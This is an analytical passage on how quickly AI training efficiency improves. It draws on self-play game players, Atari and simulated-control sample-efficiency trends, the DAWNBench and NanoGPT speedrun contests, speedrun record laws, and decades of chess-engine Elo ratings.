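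### What still helps in 2026

In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained an AlphaZero-style player from random weights in 2.5 days on eight GPUs. He kept several of KataGo's ideas, including forced playouts with pruning, global pooling and a network that grows during training. He also kept a later KataGo technique that trains more often on positions where the search disagreed with the network's initial output.

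Playout cap randomisation gave a 1.37x gain in Go but no gain, or a loss, in Braun's chess version, which gave a quarter of moves 600 playouts and the rest 150. The 150-playout searches took up 43% of the search work but supplied no main training examples. That can be worthwhile in Go because games are long and finished results take a lot of computation. Chess games are shorter, and Braun's network was already learning to predict results well enough.

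His attempts to make the search smarter mostly failed:

- A system that predicted how much search each position needed matched deep searches more closely for the same effort, but the resulting players trailed ordinary training by roughly 60 to 100 Elo.
- Stopping searches early removed about 14% of the search but shortened each training cycle by only about 3%, because other work was usually the bottleneck.
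- Sharing work between different move orders that reach the same position avoided less than 0.2% of network evaluations and made the search about 8% slower.
- A cache of earlier evaluations found a match about 1% of the time, and games ran slightly faster without it.

Each of KataGo's changes had cut training time by between 20% and 39%, while Braun gained at most a few percent from these search ideas. This is consistent with diminishing returns, as he started from a recipe that already included much of KataGo's progress. But he tested only one kind of improvement, in another game and on one machine. He also attributes his final result to the system as a whole, so there are no individual factors for the parts he kept to compare with Wu's. Some of the changes that helped, such as lower-precision arithmetic and better batching, make chips do more operations per second, and that gain wouldn't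 show up in a count of training operations.

Dividing AlphaZero's chess training compute by Braun's would not give a reliable efficiency gain, because no one has shown that the two players are equally strong. AlphaZero generated 44 million games on 5,000 chips over nine hours, and Braun's run used 3.25 million games and 20 GPU-days. AlphaZero beat a version of the chess engine Stockfish that examined about 70 million positions a second for a minute per move. Braun's player scored 53% against a newer Stockfish limited to 200,000 positions per move.

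### Games that researchers leave behind

The Dota series ends with Rerun, so it has only two systems and one efficiency gain between them. Detecting a slowdown requires at least two gains. The years since 2019 can't serve as a second data point, because if no one trains another system, the lowest known compute for that level of play stays the same whether further savings would have been easy or impossible. The returns law also predicts no progress once cumulative effort stops growing.

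A new attempt wouldn't fill the gap very well. If a team matched OpenAI Five in June 2026 with a hundredth of Rerun's compute, the doubling time over those seven years would be nearly 13 months, which would look like a dramatic slowdown from the original 25 days. But the two endpoints wouldn't show whether almost all of the gain came from general advances in reinforcement learning that happened at a steady pace, or from a few months of work in 2026.

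The team would also have trouble testing against OpenAI Five. A fair comparison needs a copy of the original player and the game it played, which was version 7.21d of Dota 2 with 17 of the 117 characters and without certain items. ImageNet lasted longer as a benchmark partly because its photographs don't change and a researcher can retrain AlexNet with little compute.

The set of cases is also biased because laboratories abandon games after succeeding at them. OpenAI ran Rerun to check its surgery method, and the run happened to produce a large saving soon after the first success. Once a laboratory has beaten the champions and finished its follow-up work, it has little reason to spend money on a third or fourth version, so the record contains first improvements without the slower (or equally fast) ones that might have followed. Go is an exception because Wu and a community of volunteers carried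 on after DeepMind stopped, but they worked mainly on making the programs stronger.

Stratego, a board game in which players hide the identity of their pieces, could supply a newer case. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced DeepNash, which reached the top three on the Gravon internet platform. Vincent de Boer, a former world champion, said he had never before seen a program come close to beating an experienced player, so DeepNash is a clear first success. But a platform ranking is a poor fixed target because it depends on who is playing. Calculating an efficiency gain would require a later program that matched DeepNash head to head, and the training compute of both.

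The first superhuman system for a game doesn't have to use much compute, either. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a superhuman player of Generals.io, an online strategy game with hidden information, trained in seven days on four GPUs. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. OpenAI Five needed thousands of GPUs over several months, although the games are too different to compare the compute directly. Before publishing, Straka and colleagues also halved the compute needed for each training iteration by training only on the moves that turned out best relative to the network's predictions. If they had saved this change for a second version, it would have been recorded as a rapid 2x gain in a new domain.

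## Atari and simulated control: trends read from published learning curves

Only a few Go and Dota 2 systems can be compared. Old Atari video games and simulated robots are much cheaper to train on, so many research groups have published results on the same tasks. Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, used these results to estimate how quickly the amount of experience needed to reach a fixed score had fallen. These rates measure sample efficiency, so they don't show how much computation was saved.

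A learning curve plots an agent's score against its experience. Dorner used each published curve to find how much experience the agent needed to first reach a chosen score, recorded the lowest amount so far each time a new paper came out, and fitted an exponential to that series. Papers that set no record still add a data point, so a long stretch without progress lengthens the doubling time.

| Tasks | What the agent receives | Doubling time |
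|---|---|---|
| 57 Atari games | The screen | 10–18 months |
| Simulated robots | The exact state of the simulation | 5–24 months (average 11) |
| Simulated robots | Camera images | 4–9 months (average 5) |

The Atari scores are medians across the games, on a scale where random play gets 0% and a professional tester with two hours' practice gets 100%.

The ranges are wide because the rate depends on the task and the score. For all five state-based robots, efficiency rose faster at the higher of two scores. For the one-legged Hopper, it doubled every 24 months at a score of 1,000 and every 8 months at 3,000. Erdil and Besiroglu's model showed the same pattern for photographs. On Atari, efficiency mostly rose more slowly at higher scores, doubling every 11 months at the level DQN reached in 2015 and every 18 months at the level of C51, a stronger agent from 2017.

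The C51 figure is very unreliable because the best result at that level changed only once in three years. The doubling time is 1.2 months if Dorner fits only the records, but 43 months if the series extends to August 2020 and includes the stagnation. At DQN's level, the same choices change the estimate only between 8 and 12 months.

Some published curves are also too coarse near the start of training to show when a fast learner reached the score, and one lucky run can remain the record for years. Dorner also chose popular tasks, and he thinks tasks probably stay popular partly because progress on them continues.

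### The benchmark from 2018

The image-based tasks improved fastest, and they come from the newest benchmark, the DeepMind Control Suite, released in 2018. But the tasks weren't very new. The suite uses the same physics engine as the state-based benchmark, and two of the four tasks Dorner studied, a walker and a running cheetah, closely resemble tasks that researchers were using by 2016. The new parts were learning the tasks from images and, in many of the papers, trying to do so with little data.

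In simulated control, an agent that sees only images must work out where its limbs are, while a state-based agent receives this information directly. State-based agents needed far less experience, which left image-based agents a lot of room to improve. Researchers narrowed the gap by adding training tasks, such as compressing and reconstructing each image, that taught agents to extract the useful information sooner. By 2021, the image-based agent EfficientZero did about as well on some control tasks as a standard algorithm given exact states (Ye, Liu and colleagues, *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, 2021).

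Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *EfficientZero V2*, tested a successor on 20 tasks, learning either from images or from states. It averaged 726 points from images and 723 from states, but the image version used twice as much experience. The remaining gap for this agent is therefore roughly a factor of two. Image-based learning could improve twice as fast as state-based learning while it was catching up, but it is unlikely to keep improving faster once it has caught up.

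The first system on the benchmark, a baseline that the suite's makers published with the tasks, was also weak. When Dorner used a fit that gave more weight to improvements over this baseline, most doubling times became even shorter.

The window was less than three years long. Ten of the twelve image-based estimates fall between 3.7 and 4.5 months, but all twelve come from the same dozen or so algorithms, so any bias in those papers would affect every task.

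Dorner gives a reason why such a trend can't last. On the Walker Walk task, a doubling time of about four and a half months would reduce the experience needed for a score of 400 to a single sample within six and a half years, after about 17 doublings, or a factor of roughly 165,000. An agent almost certainly can't learn to walk from one sample. By March 2024, the trend would have reached a few hundred samples, less than one 1,000-step attempt at the task, but Wang, Liu and colleagues were still training on it for 100,000 steps. Their final score of 889 doesn't show when the agent passed 400, but it is very unlikely to have done so during its first attempt.

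The benchmark's newness seems to me the weakest explanation. On the older state-based benchmark, the doubling time for the Humanoid at its higher score was 4.8 months, about as short as the image-based average. The gap between images and states explains more, as does the papers' focus on sample efficiency, for which Atari provides better evidence.

### Rainbow with new settings

Rainbow is a 2017 algorithm that combines six improvements to DQN. Its developers chose its settings for training on 50 million interactions per game, with each interaction usually lasting four frames.

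In March 2019 Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues introduced a much stricter test, now called Atari 100k, in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari*. An agent gets 100,000 interactions, about two hours of play, on each of 26 games. Their agent, SimPLe, learned to predict the game's screens and practised on its predictions. For comparison, they adjusted Rainbow's settings using only one game, Pong.

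Three months later, van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019) showed in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* that Rainbow with slightly different settings matched SimPLe after 70,000 interactions and had a median score about 25% higher by 100,000. Dorner estimates that this kind of retuning made Rainbow more than ten times as sample-efficient in the low-data setting.

Most of the gain came from learning more from each interaction. DQN stores its experience and updates its network once for every four interactions. Kielak (2020), in *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency*, tested a version of Rainbow with 32 times as many updates per interaction. SimPLe used 126 times as many and also had to train its model of the game, which took more than three weeks in all. If Rainbow needed a tenth of the experience but made 32 times as many updates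 per interaction, the total number of updates roughly tripled. Part of the reduction in data therefore came from using more computation.

The retuned Rainbow looks like a large advance in 2019 on a chart of the best score for each amount of data. The algorithm was two years old and Atari was older, but few people had previously tried to get good scores from two hours of play. The gains were easy because the goal was new. The same could happen in any mature field when researchers start trying to use less of a resource they had ignored.

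The retuned agents aren't part of the 10-to-18-month estimates, which use all 57 games. Dorner still worries that growing attention to sample efficiency inflated his trends. He couldn't retune the early algorithms, and he expects progress to slow if much of it came from tuning rather than new ideas. But if early authors had badly neglected sample efficiency, their algorithms should have needed far more samples than the fitted trend implies, and he finds little sign of this.

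### The stall of 2016

Atari progress nearly stopped for a while. C51 came more than a year and a half after Dueling DQN, the previous leader, and was only marginally better. C51 introduced the idea of predicting the whole range of possible future scores instead of just their average. Other researchers soon refined this distributional approach and combined it with older methods, and progress resumed.

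Dorner suggests that researchers had found most of the easy improvements in 2015 and that the 2017 breakthrough made more available. This would be an example of overlapping S-curves, and it has some independent support because the date of the new method is known. C51's small initial advantage also fits this account. The burst was short, and by mid-2018 the leading agents relied on other ideas.

But the old ideas hadn't run out in 2016. Four of Rainbow's six components were available by the end of 2015, and someone could have combined them during the stall. One of the four, which adds up the rewards from several steps before estimating the rest, dates from 1988. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) describes it as one of Rainbow's most important parts, because removing it caused a large drop in performance. We don't know how many people were working on the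 problem in 2016, so we can't tell how much of the stall came from a shortage of ideas.

### From Agent57 to MEME

DeepMind's Agent57 (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, *Agent57*, 2020) was the first agent to beat the human benchmark on all 57 Atari games. It needed 78 billion frames per game. In September 2022, *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues) reported that a new agent, MEME, had done the same in 390 million.

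That is a 200-fold gain in two and a half years, or 8.3x a year, with a doubling time just under four months. But this figure depends on the slowest game for each agent. The gain for the median game was 35x, or 4.2x a year, with a doubling time of nearly six months. Gains on individual games ranged from 9x to 721x.

Even the median rate is about twice as fast as Dorner's estimates for Atari. The pattern resembles OpenAI's Rerun. Agent57 was built to succeed on every game, while the largest projects were using more and more experience. By Dorner's count, the most frames anyone used per game rose 450-fold between DQN and Agent57. MEME cut the requirement to about twice DQN's 200 million frames. Three of Agent57's authors also worked on MEME, so a good part of the gain came from one laboratory improving on its own first success.

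MEME substantially changed how Agent57 learns. Agent57 trains 32 policies, some cautious and some exploratory, and uses each piece of experience to train only the policy that collected it, while MEME uses it to train all of them. Agents of this kind usually learn from a delayed copy of their own predictions, which is stable but slow. Kapturowski and colleagues used the current network's predictions instead. To keep training stable, when a prediction had already moved too far from the delayed copy's, they ignored updates that would push it further away. Reversing this change hurt performance more than removing any other component they tested.

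These two agents give only one rate, so they can't show whether progress later slowed.

### Atari since 2020

The comparison at DQN's level can be extended to 2023. Schwarzer and colleagues tested their agent, BBF, on 55 Atari games. After two hours of play, it roughly matched DQN after 256 hours, or 128 times as much play. In another comparison, they put the difference in training data at 500-fold. DQN's results appeared in February 2015 and BBF's in May 2023, so data efficiency doubled about every 14 months by the first figure and every 11 by the second. Dorner estimated a doubling time of 11 months for the same level, using results published up to November 2019. The scoring methods differ, but there is no clear sign of a slowdown over these eight years.

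The Atari 100k records look quite different. The scores below come from one table by Wang, Liu and colleagues, in which a score of 1 is human level. The last two columns give the average yearly growth since the previous row.

| Agent | Date | Median | Mean | Growth in median | Growth in mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe | March 2019 | 0.14 | 0.44 | – | – |
| SPR | July 2020 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 2.2x | 1.4x |
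| EfficientZero | November 2021 | 1.09 | 1.95 | 2.1x | 2.1x |
| EfficientZero V2 | March 2024 | 1.29 | 2.43 | 1.07x | 1.10x |

Growth in the mean slowed from roughly a doubling each year to less than a tenth of that rate. It slowed in absolute terms too, from about 0.9 a year between SPR and EfficientZero to only 0.2 a year afterwards. The last gain was also narrow. Two games, Asterix and Demon Attack, account for more than three-quarters of the rise in the mean, and the number of games above human level went from 14 to 15.

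Scores for a fixed amount of experience are improving more slowly, but this doesn't necessarily mean that efficiency gains are slowing. BBF and EfficientZero had almost the same average score over the middle half of their results (1.05 and 1.02, respectively), but BBF used at most a quarter of the GPU time. Efficiency in GPU time therefore doubled at least twice in 18 months, which the scores don't reflect.

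The 2024 record still stood in July 2025, according to *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025). Other recent agents have scored lower, partly because their makers had different aims. *Simulus* (2025) reports a mean score of 1.65 for an agent that learns a model of each game. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) describes a single model that plays all 26 games and averages 1.10. In *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), agents still trained on 200 million frames per game, as DQN did in 2015.

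Further gains can also require much more compute. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, combined five copies of BBF and raised its score from 0.84 to 0.96 with eight times the GPU time. They used a setting that needs less compute than BBF's best, so the result is below the 1.05 that BBF reached in 2023. BBF itself had scored two-thirds higher than the agent it was based on, with nearly the same compute. This contrast is consistent with diminishing returns, but it comes from only one pair of papers.

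The test may also have little room left to show further gains. Kapturowski and colleagues argue that limiting agents to two hours of play encourages researchers to concentrate on games that are easy to explore, and that some games may be impossible to learn from scratch in that time. In Private Eye, where rewards are hard to find, EfficientZero V2 scored about 100 points, compared with 69,571 for the human tester. Halving the experience an agent needs on the other games would not raise its score on this one.

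## Open contests on a fixed target: every improvement on record

The Atari trends depend on which scores and learning curves researchers happened to publish. In an open contest, the organisers fix the target and the way of measuring it, and each improvement goes on record with its date. The record also starts before anyone has tried to reach that exact target efficiently.

### DAWNBench

Entrants to DAWNBench, a contest from 2017, tried to train an ImageNet classifier to 92.9% top-five accuracy for the least money or in the least time. Hernandez and Brown report that the cost fell from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184. Dorner points out that a second early entry cost only $1,113, and starting from that entry roughly halves the gain, to a factor of 88.

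Hernandez and Brown date the $12.60 run to September 2017, but they probably meant 2018. Dorner places the first entries in October 2017 and the cheapest in September 2018. Over those eleven months, the cost halved every six or seven weeks.

Better algorithms can account for only a small part of this. At Hernandez and Brown's 17-month doubling time for this accuracy, algorithmic progress would give a 1.6x gain in eleven months. Chips improving at the Moore's law rate would give another 1.4x. Together they account for little more than a factor of two, leaving a factor of 40 to 85 to explain. Some of that came from cheaper cloud computing and entrants keeping their chips busier. Some may have come from training shortcuts that Hernandez and Brown missed because they mostly used standard settings.

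Another entry cut the training time from just over ten days to 18 minutes, an 808-fold speedup, while the cost fell only about ninefold. Its makers were therefore spending money about 90 times as fast as the first entrant, so most of the speedup came from using more or faster hardware. DAWNBench is good evidence that a price can fall sharply once people start competing to lower it, but very weak evidence of how quickly algorithms improve in a new domain.

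### The NanoGPT speedrun

A contest with fixed hardware avoids most of these problems. In May 2024, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy trained a copy of the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, in 45 minutes on eight H100 GPUs. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) made this the starting point for a contest to reach the same result in the least time on the same number of GPUs.

The target is a loss of 3.28 on held-out text from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). At a loss of 3.28, the model gives the correct token a geometric average probability of about 1 in 27. Entrants can change almost anything except the text. If they change the learning method, they must submit enough runs to show that the average loss meets the target, because the result varies slightly from run to run.

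METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, analysed the contest in April 2026. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31x speedup.

Most of that improvement came early. The first 20 records cut the time to 2.99 minutes by 16 January 2025, a 15x gain in 233 days, or a doubling of speed every two months. The next 57 records brought only a 2.1x gain in about 14 months, or a doubling roughly every 13 months. Both figures are doubling times at the same level of performance, so the roughly sixfold slowdown isn't an artefact of the units.

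A finer division of the same log, with a later submission added at the end, looks less like a smooth decline.

| Period | Record (minutes) | Speedup | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May to 4 October 2024 | 45 to 24.9 | 1.8x | 5 months |
| 4 October 2024 to 26 January 2025 | 24.9 to 2.93 | 8.5x | 5 weeks |
| 26 January to 13 July 2025 | 3.01 to 2.86 | 1.05x | 6 years |
| 13 July to 24 October 2025 | 2.86 to 2.35 | 1.22x | 12 months |
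| 24 October 2025 to March 2026 | 2.35 to 1.43 | 1.64x | 6–7 months |
| March to May 2026 | 1.43 to 1.35 | 1.06x | 2–3 years |

The third row starts at 3.01 rather than 2.93 because the organisers changed the timing rules and updated the software, which made the same program slower.

The fastest period began more than four months after the contest did. Jordan set one record within nine days of the baseline, and then there were none until October, when other people began to join. One contributor, classiclarryd, was also important to the revival in the summer of 2025, and contributed to nine of the seventeen records between July and October, according to the October 2025 version of *Modded-NanoGPT*. The log doesn't show how many hours anyone worked, so this evidence is circumstantial, but the timing is what the effort explanation predicts.

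Changes in effort can't explain the whole slowdown, though. The contest had nine listed contributors in February 2025 and 36 by March 2026. The rate of new records also rose, from about 2.5 a month before record 20 to four a month afterwards. But the average record cut the time by 13% up to January 2025 and by only 1.3% after that.

Times have continued to fall slowly since March 2026. In May, *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) described a submission of 81.2 seconds. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* later claimed 77.5 seconds for an automated system, against an existing record of 79.7. The doubling time since January 2025 is between 13 and 17 months, depending on when the 77.5-second run took place between late May and early October.

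### A new target with old ideas

The speedrun has a second track that comes close to a natural experiment. Its target is a loss of 2.92, which Karpathy's code reached in 5.8 hours with a larger model of 350 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). In January 2025, Jordan scaled up the winning program from the small track and cut the time to 29.3 minutes. This 12x gain came in a single record, from ideas people had already found for the smaller model.

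Three months and six records later, the time was 24.5 minutes. Over that period, speed was doubling about once a year, or more slowly if we allow for a compiler setting that the organisers permitted partway through. This was close to the later pace on the small track, even though the second track had only just opened. A new target was not enough to make progress fast here, because the best ideas had already gone into the first record.

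This is only one case, and the two targets are very similar. It still suggests that the age of the contest matters less than how many ideas its entrants haven't yet used.

METR's analysis of the main track supports this. With help from an AI model, the analyst sorted the records by whether the main idea was imported directly from a paper or software library, adapted with significant changes, or invented in the speedrun.

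| Origin | Combined speedup | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Imported | 6.7x | 55% |
| Adapted | 3.0x | 32% |
| Invented | 1.6x | 14% |

The factors multiply to the total of about 31x. Early entrants mostly updated the old design with techniques already common elsewhere, such as a better way to represent each token's position in the text. Record 12, which cut the time by 30%, mainly involved switching to a newly released library for attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to each other. METR counts only one of the first 20 records as an invention, compared with a third of the later ones.

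The one early invention was Muon, a new rule for adjusting the network's weights. A few directions can dominate an ordinary update, so Muon rebalances each update to give all directions nearly equal strength. Jordan estimates that this makes training about 1.5 times as sample-efficient while adding less than 2% to the training time. The developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large language models, later adopted it. But even Muon wasn't wholly new, since Jordan worked out many of its details in an earlier contest on small photographs, and a draft by two other researchers prompted the central calculation. Whether an idea counts as invented or adapted therefore depends a good deal on who is classifying it.

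METR also rated how hard each idea was to think of. Shallow and moderate ideas account for about 21x of the 31x, which leaves a factor of about 1.5x for the deep ones. Some of the deep ideas came late. Record 58 introduced a new form of attention that works on pairs of heads (the units that compute attention in parallel), and record 62 added a table that gives the model extra information about each pair of adjacent tokens. Late entrants were still having good ideas, but there was less training time left to save. Many of the improvements from the summer of 2025 had not appeared anywhere outside the contest, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*.

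A large early gain is easier to get when the contest starts from simple code. *Modded-NanoGPT* inspired a similar contest for a small model that makes predictions from tables of data. *Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining* reports that entrants cut the model's training time from 74 minutes to under one, an 81x speedup, while using 22 times fewer training datasets. The doubling time can't be calculated without dates for the successive records, but a gain this large is not unusual.

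### Seven years of progress in 22 months

Gundlach estimates in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* that the FLOP needed to train GPT-2 has fallen by a factor of 1.61 a year since 2019. METR cites a second analysis with a similar result and gives the range as 1.6x to 1.7x. The speedrun's gain of 31x in 22 months is about 6.5x a year, so progress in the contest appears to have been much faster than the long-run rate.

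But these are largely the same gain divided by different lengths of time. Gundlach spreads an overall improvement of nearly 30x over the seven years from GPT-2 to 2026. Karpathy's 2024 program was close to GPT-2 in design, so it left out much of what researchers had learned since. When contestants added those ideas one after another, several years of other people's work showed up as a few months of progress.

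If borrowing caused the surge, progress should afterwards have settled near the pace of the wider field, and it roughly did. The contest's later doubling time of 13 months is 1.9x a year, while *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which Gundlach co-wrote, implies about 1.58x a year from 2012 to 2023 for models of similar size. Two things weaken this evidence. The contest's later rate averages a stall and two faster periods, and the entrants were by then inventing many of their own ideas.

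The comparison also mixes wall-clock time with FLOP, but within the contest this makes little difference. By February 2025, the best program was 15 times as fast as the baseline and used about one-fourteenth as many tokens, so almost all of the gain came from learning more from each token. Gundlach had AI tools estimate the FLOP for each record and found that other savings, such as keeping the chips busier, contributed only about 1.1x up to 2026. Karpathy's baseline had already used the hardware well.

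The difference since 2019 is much larger. METR cites an estimate by Parker Whitfill that training is now 707 times as fast on the same hardware, or about 2.6x a year. Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2026), finds that the cost of training the largest GPT-2 fell from about $43,000 to $73, or 2.5x a year. That drop also reflects cheaper chips, which Gundlach thinks account for roughly a factor of ten.

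Some of the speedrun's gains wouldn't carry over to a bigger model. Jordan scaled up the program of 18 October 2024 to 1.5 billion parameters and matched the largest GPT-2 on a test of common sense, spending 2.5 times less than Karpathy had. On the small model, that day's programs were 3.4 to 3.8 times as fast as the baseline. Jordan agrees that some of the techniques are unlikely to scale.

### How much work a late record takes

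A list of records leaves out the failures, which makes it hard to tell how quickly returns to effort are falling. djdumpling's account of the 81.2-second submission includes them. Three students tried a couple of dozen changes; nearly all failed, and the rest saved 0.6 seconds in total. In June 2024, Jordan had saved more than 13 minutes by adjusting the learning rate and adding one standard technique.

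Many of their attempts failed because any replacement for part of the program had to beat a version that other people had been tuning for months. Several new optimisers needed more than 1,500 steps to become useful, but the whole run lasted only about that long. Other changes reduced the amount of calculation in theory but forced the software to recompile the program, which took more time than the changes saved.

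The change that worked added a calculation to the attention layers, where each token gathers information from other tokens and also from itself. The part it gets from itself is mostly redundant, because the network carries that information forward anyway. A published technique removes this part completely, but when the students tried it, the loss stayed just above 3.28. They then let the network learn how much to remove for each attention head, starting from zero. This improved the loss enough to shorten training from 1,440 scheduled steps to 1,410. On their test machine, running fewer steps saved 1.6 seconds, but the new calculation added 1.1 seconds.

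Small gains also take many runs to confirm. The final loss varies from run to run by about 0.0014, so the students ran promising changes at least eight times. An improvement half as large takes about four times as many runs to distinguish from noise. Testing would therefore take more runs as gains shrank, even if good ideas were no harder to think of. The choice of machine also matters at this scale. A program that took about 82 seconds on the official hardware took 86 on a rented machine with the same type of chip, a difference several times larger than the gain the students were trying to measure.

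AI systems could greatly reduce the effort this kind of search takes. METR counts four records, set between late 2025 and early 2026, that are credited jointly to a person and an AI system. One of these systems, Station, found that the compiled program had been ignoring a setting for months without anyone noticing. METR rated none of the four as deep, but says they look much like recent human records. It can't tell how much the people guided the systems, or how many attempts failed.

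Recursive's 77.5 seconds would be a 2.8% cut, larger than most recent records but far below the pace of 2024. Recursive also reports an improvement equivalent to a 1.3x speedup on a newer benchmark based on Karpathy's nanochat project. We would expect this larger gain if the newer benchmark had more easy improvements left, although Recursive may have spent different amounts of computing on the two. Prime Intellect, another AI company, ran AI agents on a related contest for optimisers. The agents were good at tuning settings and combining methods, but struggled to find new ideas and needed new human records to keep improving.

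### The record law

Video-game speedrunning provides many more series of this kind. Players compete to finish a game as fast as possible under agreed rules, and a public website keeps the records. Erdil and Sevilla collected 1,731 world records in 25 categories, where a category is a game together with a set of rules. They fitted the law

ln(R_t / R_{t+1}) = A × t^β

where *R_t* is the time of the *t*th record. When they fitted it to the first ten records in each category, they got *A* ≈ 0.13 and β ≈ −1.30. The first improvement is then 0.13 on the logarithmic scale, which is a cut of about 12%. The tenth is 20 times smaller, at about 0.7%.

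The times have a limit only if improvements shrink faster than 1/*t*, which means an exponent below −1. At exactly −1, each doubling in the number of records would add the same amount of improvement. At −1.30, each doubling adds about 0.81 times as much as the one before (2^−0.30), so the typical time never falls below about 60% of the first record.

The limit for games is doubtful, because the exponent changes with more data. Using the first 50 records, Erdil and Sevilla got −0.93, which narrowly implies no limit, and they say they can't tell whether a typical game has one. The difference hardly matters in practice, because even with an exponent of −0.93, a typical category would need about 500 records to halve its initial time and more than 50,000 to halve it again.

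The same law, fitted to error rates on machine-learning benchmarks, had an exponent of −0.57. The fit used a log-odds scale, on which going from 2% to 1% counts for about as much as going from 4% to 2%. On that scale, each doubling in the number of records adds about 1.34 times as much improvement as the previous doubling, so the total has no limit. A benchmark that started at 50% error would reach about 27% after ten typical improvements and 4% after a hundred.

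No benchmark in Erdil and Sevilla's data had more than 13 improvements, so any estimate for the hundredth is a long extrapolation. They suspect that most benchmarks do have some error that no system can remove, and expect returns to diminish faster as systems approach it. The conclusion also depends on the shape of the curve. If improvements shrink exponentially instead of as a power law, their total is always finite. The exponential model predicted the final improvement in each series almost as well as the power law, with an average error of 10.8% against 10.6%.

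Gains from successive NanoGPT records shrank at a similar rate to those from the game records. The average logarithmic gain per record was about 11 times smaller for the 57 records after the twentieth than for the earlier ones. Over the same record numbers, the game law gives a drop of about 7x with an exponent of −0.93 and 17x with −1.30. Video game speedrunners have no research literature to borrow from, so borrowing can't be the only reason early improvements are large.

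The law describes progress per record, though, not per year. Progress slows in calendar time if records arrive at a steady rate, but an exponent of −1 gives a constant rate of improvement for as long as the number of records grows exponentially. Part of the decline in the size of improvements may also come from people submitting smaller gains, rather than from slower progress. A NanoGPT entrant in October 2024 had little reason to submit a 1% gain separately when there were changes worth 30%, but a year later 1% was enough for a record.

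Effort may also affect the pattern in the game data. Erdil and Sevilla suggest that a popular game may at first attract far more effort than its difficulty calls for, which would produce large early gains that then shrink. They tested a standard economic model with this feature, but it fitted the records poorly. They also only included categories with at least 50 records, which excludes any game where players gave up or ran out of improvements sooner.

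In a few categories, progress was slow for a long time and then suddenly sped up a lot. Erdil and Sevilla call these trend breaks, and left them out of their model because there were too few to study. No category appeared to have more than one, though each had at least 50 records. If the breaks come from new methods that open up further improvements, such methods are rare in games. Progress in the NanoGPT speedrun has already sped up again once, after the stall in early 2025, but during that recovery people were joining the contest as well as finding new ideas.

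## Chess, early computer Go and optimisation software: series that run for decades

The NanoGPT speedrun slowed within its first year, but two years is too short to show what happens as a field matures. Chess programs, Go programs from before AlphaGo, and optimisation software have records that go back decades. Most of these programs used little or no training, so efficiency here means how little computation a program needs to choose a move or solve a problem.

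### Chess

Chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades, by Grace's estimate, and the ratings show no early surge. The rating of the best program on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list rose fairly smoothly at that pace from 1985 to 2007, and a 1994 estimate put the growth since 1960 at about 40 points a year. The earliest ratings are very rough, though. The first program to play in a tournament, MacHack in 1967, drew one game and lost four.

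Ratings stopped rising steadily around 2008. Almost all the progress Grace could find between 2006 and 2013 came in one jump, when a new version of the leading engine, Rybka, appeared, and ratings then stayed flat. The jump looks even larger on the Swedish list because its organisers switched to faster computers at the same time, which added about 120 points.

Progress was flat in this period even though engine authors were sharing more of their work. Robert Houdart, whose engine Houdini led the field in 2013, said it would not have been nearly as strong without ideas from two open-source engines, IPPOLIT and Stockfish. Grace looked for a general speedup that could be due to open source and didn't find one.

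Progress later resumed. In 2013 the best engine on comparable hardware had a rating of about 3,150. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) gives Stockfish a rating of 3,547 in July 2021. If the two ratings are on the same scale, engines were again gaining about 50 points a year. This is only a rough check, since the people who run rating lists sometimes change their hardware and methods.

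Neural networks reached chess in the same period. AlphaZero beat Stockfish in 2017, and volunteers began reproducing its method in Leela Chess Zero in 2018. In 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to judge positions, using a technique from shogi programs. They also test proposed changes publicly over thousands of games on volunteers' computers, which lets them detect gains of only a few rating points. The ratings don't show how much of Stockfish's improvement came from the network and how much came from this testing.

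Recent ratings are harder to interpret because top engines draw so many of their games. Suppose half the games between two engines are draws and the stronger engine wins the rest. It scores 75%, which implies a lead of 191 Elo points. If 90% of the games are draws and it still wins the rest, it scores 55%, which implies a lead of only 35 points. Elo gains could therefore shrink as play approaches perfection, even if developers kept saving computing as quickly as before.

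### What steady Elo implies about efficiency

Grace attributes roughly half of the progress in chess to faster hardware, which leaves about 25 points a year for software. Chess forums put the value of doubling a processor's speed at 60 points. The team behind Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov, planned on 200 points for a tenfold increase in speed, which is also 60 per doubling. Dividing one number by the other gives the time software takes to double efficiency:

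60 points per doubling ÷ 25 points a year = 2.4 years

But the number of rating points gained per doubling probably changed. The 1970s experiments with Belle imply about 77 points per doubling for programs rated below 2,000, and fewer for stronger ones. When Grace broke down the effect of the Swedish hardware change, she could attribute only 0 to 30 points to the doubling of processor speed.

The table assumes that hardware speed doubles every two years. If each doubling adds fewer points, a steady gain of 50 points a year requires more doublings. Hardware then accounts for less of the total, so software must account for more.

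| Points per doubling | From hardware, per year | From software, per year | Doubling time for software efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77 | 38 | 12 | 6–7 years |
| 60 | 30 | 20 | 3 years |
| 30 | 15 | 35 | 10 months |

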